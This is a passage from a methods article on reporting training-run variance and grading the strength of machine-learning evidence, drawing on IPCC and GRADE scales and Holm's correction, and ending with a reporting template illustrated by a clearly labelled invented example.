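| ACL checklist | The same numbers, for results from several experiments | Number only | Number only |
| STREAM | A measure of uncertainty for every result | Number of runs, for full credit | No criterion |
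| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Voluntary practices for benchmark tests | Within its scope | Outside its three stages |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical models of benchmark results | Within its scope | Outside its stated aim |

### How often researchers report uncertainty

Many published results have no error bars. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools. Of 28 sets of results, 21 had only point estimates, which are single numbers with no measure of variability. Four included variability for every result, and three included it for some results.

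This sample is small and comes from one field. Even if the 28 sets were independent, the 95% interval for the share of bare point estimates would run from 57% to 87%. The share that measured training variance is at most the remaining quarter and may be lower, because the review counted any measure of variability, including confidence intervals that cover only test cases.

Error bars can leave out the largest source of uncertainty, which was the choice of threshold for discrimination when Wilson and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment. In that experiment, a language model ranked the résumés of equally qualified candidates whose names suggested different races and genders. The team compared white men and Black men by dividing the lower selection rate by the higher one. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 counts as discriminatory. By that rule, discrimination occurred in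 55.4% of cases (interval 54.1% to 56.7%). With a threshold of 0.666, which comes from a significance test, it occurred in 20.7% of cases (interval 19.7% to 21.8%).

Each interval is less than 3 points wide, but changing the threshold moves the estimate by 35 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest reporting the probability as a range from about 20% to 57%. That range describes only one trained model, so including retrained models could widen it.

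Some careful language-model studies rely on a single seed, including the EMERGE comparison by Domingues and colleagues and the hyperparameter sweep by O'Neill and colleagues. The review does not cover how many papers do this. Anyone counting them would need to record what each error bar covers.

### Ways to grade a conclusion

Even when results have good error bars, readers have to judge how far to trust a conclusion. Climate science and medicine have formal grades for this, and some machine-learning researchers have begun to define their own.

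The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for the support behind a finding and the probability of an outcome. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then uses both ratings to set a level of confidence, from very low to very high. When it can estimate a probability, it uses a likelihood term, such as "likely" (at least 66%), "very likely" (at least 90%) or "virtually certain" (at least 99%).

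Separate scales for probability and for the strength of the knowledge behind it would be useful for training results, because an 80% chance that one recipe beats another could come from fifty training runs or from an expert's guess after one. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar practice in risk science, where analysts grade the knowledge behind a probability as strong, moderate or weak.

The IPCC's confidence levels depend on expert judgement, and agreement between studies can be misleading when they share a source of error. For example, ten teams that fine-tune the same released checkpoint may agree closely on a result that would change if the model were pretrained with a different random seed.

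GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, has more explicit rules. It grades the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the grade for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, publication bias or indirectness, meaning the evidence concerns different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in question. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

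Training experiments fit this scheme fairly well. A controlled experiment that changes one setting resembles a randomised trial, while a comparison of released models resembles an observational study. Reviewers could lower the grade for imprecision if an experiment used only three seeds, and for indirectness if the evidence came from much smaller models. But they would still have to judge how serious each problem is, so two reviewers could grade the same evidence differently.

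*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Cochrane collection of medical reviews states the certainty of its main findings and updates them as evidence accumulates. The paper cites earlier research in which most of Cochrane's conclusions stayed stable over time. This is encouraging for careful reviewing in general, though a conclusion can also stay the same because little new evidence has appeared.

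A purely statistical rule leaves less room for judgement. In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (October 2026) applied such a rule to LoRA variants that freeze one of the two add-on matrices, A or B, and train the other. They filled the frozen matrix with either the strongest or the weakest directions in the original weights, so most settings gave two comparisons between freezing A and freezing B. The main results use eight seeds.

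The researchers call a difference "established" if its confidence interval excludes zero at a level they chose before the test. Otherwise they write "not detected" and give the largest effect in the expected direction that the interval allows. For one comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model, this upper limit was 6.45 points, so the experiment did not rule out a sizeable effect.

The study had 258 primary tests, of which 151 gave established differences. Since some could have passed by chance, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth added Holm's correction after seeing the results:

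1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/258, or about 0.0002, the next with 0.05/257, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold and accept only the results before it.

This keeps the chance of accepting even one false positive at or below 5%. Of the 151 established differences, 117 survived.

The rule's main weakness is that "established" sounds stronger than it is. One established difference was only 0.73 points and did not hold after the correction. Others held only under particular conditions. On a set of science questions, freezing A beat freezing B by 8.6 and 10.1 points after 49 training steps, but the lead disappeared by the end of runs with four times the training budget. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth report these limits, but someone repeating the one-word grade can easily leave them out. The rule also does not consider independent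 replication, so an established result is still far from settled.

The intervals also treat the learning rate as fixed, although the researchers chose it from noisy validation scores. When they simulated that noise for the science questions, their selection rule picked a different rate in 12% to 66% of simulations, depending on the variant. Across the study, 128 selections ended in a tie between two rates. For one mixture of tasks, they retrained with the other tied rate, and freezing A still did better in all six comparisons. This supports the result for that mixture but does not test every established effect.

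### The dispute over cost

Repeated training can take a huge amount of computing. If single runs vary by 5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two recipes takes 98 runs of each. Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model once takes 15,000 processor-hours, so the full comparison would take about 2.9 million. Strictly requiring repeated runs would exclude many university groups and make some research on large models impossible.

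Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, objects to the NeurIPS rules for other reasons. He agrees that researchers should check whether a result is stable, but considers the growing list of statistical requirements arbitrary. He describes training a neural network for classification as stable and some uses of reinforcement learning as wildly variable. If that distinction holds, researchers could save repeated runs for unstable methods.

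It is hard to know in advance whether one seed is enough for a result, because stability across seeds depends on the measure as well as the method. For example, the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different seeds varied much more in accuracy on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones. A researcher who checked only accuracy on ordinary photographs would have concluded that one seed was enough.

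Some projects could also repeat more runs without using more computation. A team that trains 200 configurations once each could train 40 of them five times instead. NeurIPS asks authors to state the computation used for each run and for the whole project, including failed experiments. These figures would help reviewers judge whether a team had enough computation to repeat its runs.

One way to reduce the compute needed is to repeat training only at small scale. The LoRA study's results can be used to test this approach. On its two main tasks at rank 8, freezing A led by 4.8 to 7.3 points in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and by 1.7 to 7.0 points in an 8-billion-parameter model. The direction was the same in all four comparisons, but for the larger model the lead was established in only two. The small-model results therefore predicted the direction of the difference better than its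 size.

Training variance can also change with scale. It increased with scale in the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues and may have decreased in the pretraining runs of Fehlauer and colleagues. An error bar from a small model may therefore be too wide or too narrow for a large one. Small experiments are still worth doing because they can expose a fragile result with little compute.

Another option is to repeat only the comparison on which the main conclusion depends, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did in their study of pre-pretraining.

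However, choosing the comparison with the largest gain can bias the estimate of that gain. Suppose a team makes 12 comparisons in which the true difference is zero and chance produces a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest apparent gain will average about 3.3 points. If the team repeats only that comparison, it should estimate the gain from the new runs alone.

Repeating the decisive comparison with new seeds also cannot reveal errors that every run shares. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth tested PiCa, another method that adds a small number of trained weights. At PiCa's published learning rate, it beat an ordinary LoRA of about the same size by 6.05 points in two settings, averaged over eight seeds. When they tuned the learning rate for both methods, they detected no difference in any setting. More seeds at the published rate would only have made PiCa's lead look more certain. Following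 a rule they had set in advance, they reported the weaker result and claimed no lead for PiCa.

Developers can also publish checkpoints so that other researchers can repeat the later stages of training, which take less compute. The refusal study by Chang and colleagues depended on base models that another group had released. With models from only one pretraining run per corpus, Chang and colleagues would have missed the effect of the pretraining seed. Two or three final checkpoints from separate pretraining runs would therefore be more useful for such studies than many checkpoints from one run.

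Commercial developers may be unwilling to publish their weights. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and its report includes a statement from that body. A similar arrangement could let outsiders check repeated training runs without the developer making the models public.

Narrowing a claim takes no extra work. A developer with one model can report that this model refuses 70% of a set of harmful requests, without attributing the rate to the training recipe. NeurIPS asks authors to match their claims to how far the results should generalise, and to discuss limits such as having only a few runs.

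A claim limited to one trained model is enough for someone who will use that model, but not for a developer choosing a recipe for the next one. Readers may also overlook the limit, especially if the title or abstract names a method. The cost of training can justify publishing a result from a single run, but not a general claim that the run doesn't support. When a paper recommends a recipe, its authors should at least repeat the comparison that supports it with new training runs, or state clearly that they have not measured training variance.

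### A reporting template

A short template can record what a result covers and how far the evidence goes. The grades below follow from the definitions of "robust" and "settled" and apply to one named change at a time:

- Observed: there is one training run, or one pair of runs for a contrast.
- Unresolved: there are repeated runs, but the interval lies partly inside and partly outside the margin.
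- Variable: the interval lies entirely outside the margin.
- Robust: the interval lies entirely inside the margin.
- Settled: the result meets the full definition, including independent replication.

Suppose a developer compares two safety recipes on base model X, using six pairs of runs with different post-training seeds. Recipe B raises the refusal rate by 8.1, 9.4, 8.8, 9.9, 8.3 and 9.5 points. The average is 9.0 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.72. Robustness to a new seed depends on where the next pair is likely to fall, which a 95% prediction interval estimates:

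average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

With n = 6 pairs, t is 2.57, and the interval runs from 7.0 to 11.0 points. A confidence interval for the average would be narrower, from 8.2 to 9.8, but would not show how much a single new pair could differ.

The developer also trains six pairs with twice the learning rate and six on base model Y. For these changes, the template uses the 90% interval for the difference between the average contrasts, as in an equivalence test.

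| Entry | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Refusal rate with recipe B minus refusal rate with recipe A, on 2,000 harmful prompts |
| Number of runs | Six pairs in each of three settings, 36 runs in total |
| Average and spread on base model X | 9.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.72 across pairs |
| Equivalence margin | 3 points, chosen before training |
| New post-training seed | Next pair expected between 7.0 and 11.0 points: robust |
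| Twice the learning rate | Average contrast rises by 0.5 points (interval −0.2 to 1.2): robust |
| Base model Y | Average contrast falls by 4.8 points (interval −5.8 to −3.8): variable |
| Untested changes | Pretraining seed, data draw, larger models, later reinforcement learning, new prompts |
| Overall grade | Robust to the post-training seed and the higher learning rate on base model X; not settled |

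On base model Y, recipe B raises refusals by 4.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the next pair should show a gain of between 1.1 and 7.3 points. The developer can therefore claim that B increases refusals on both base models, but should give the 9-point figure only for X.

A developer with only enough computation for one pair of runs could still fill in the template. They would enter "not measured" for the spread, move all the changes to the untested row, and enter "observed" for the grade. The claim would then cover only those two trained models.
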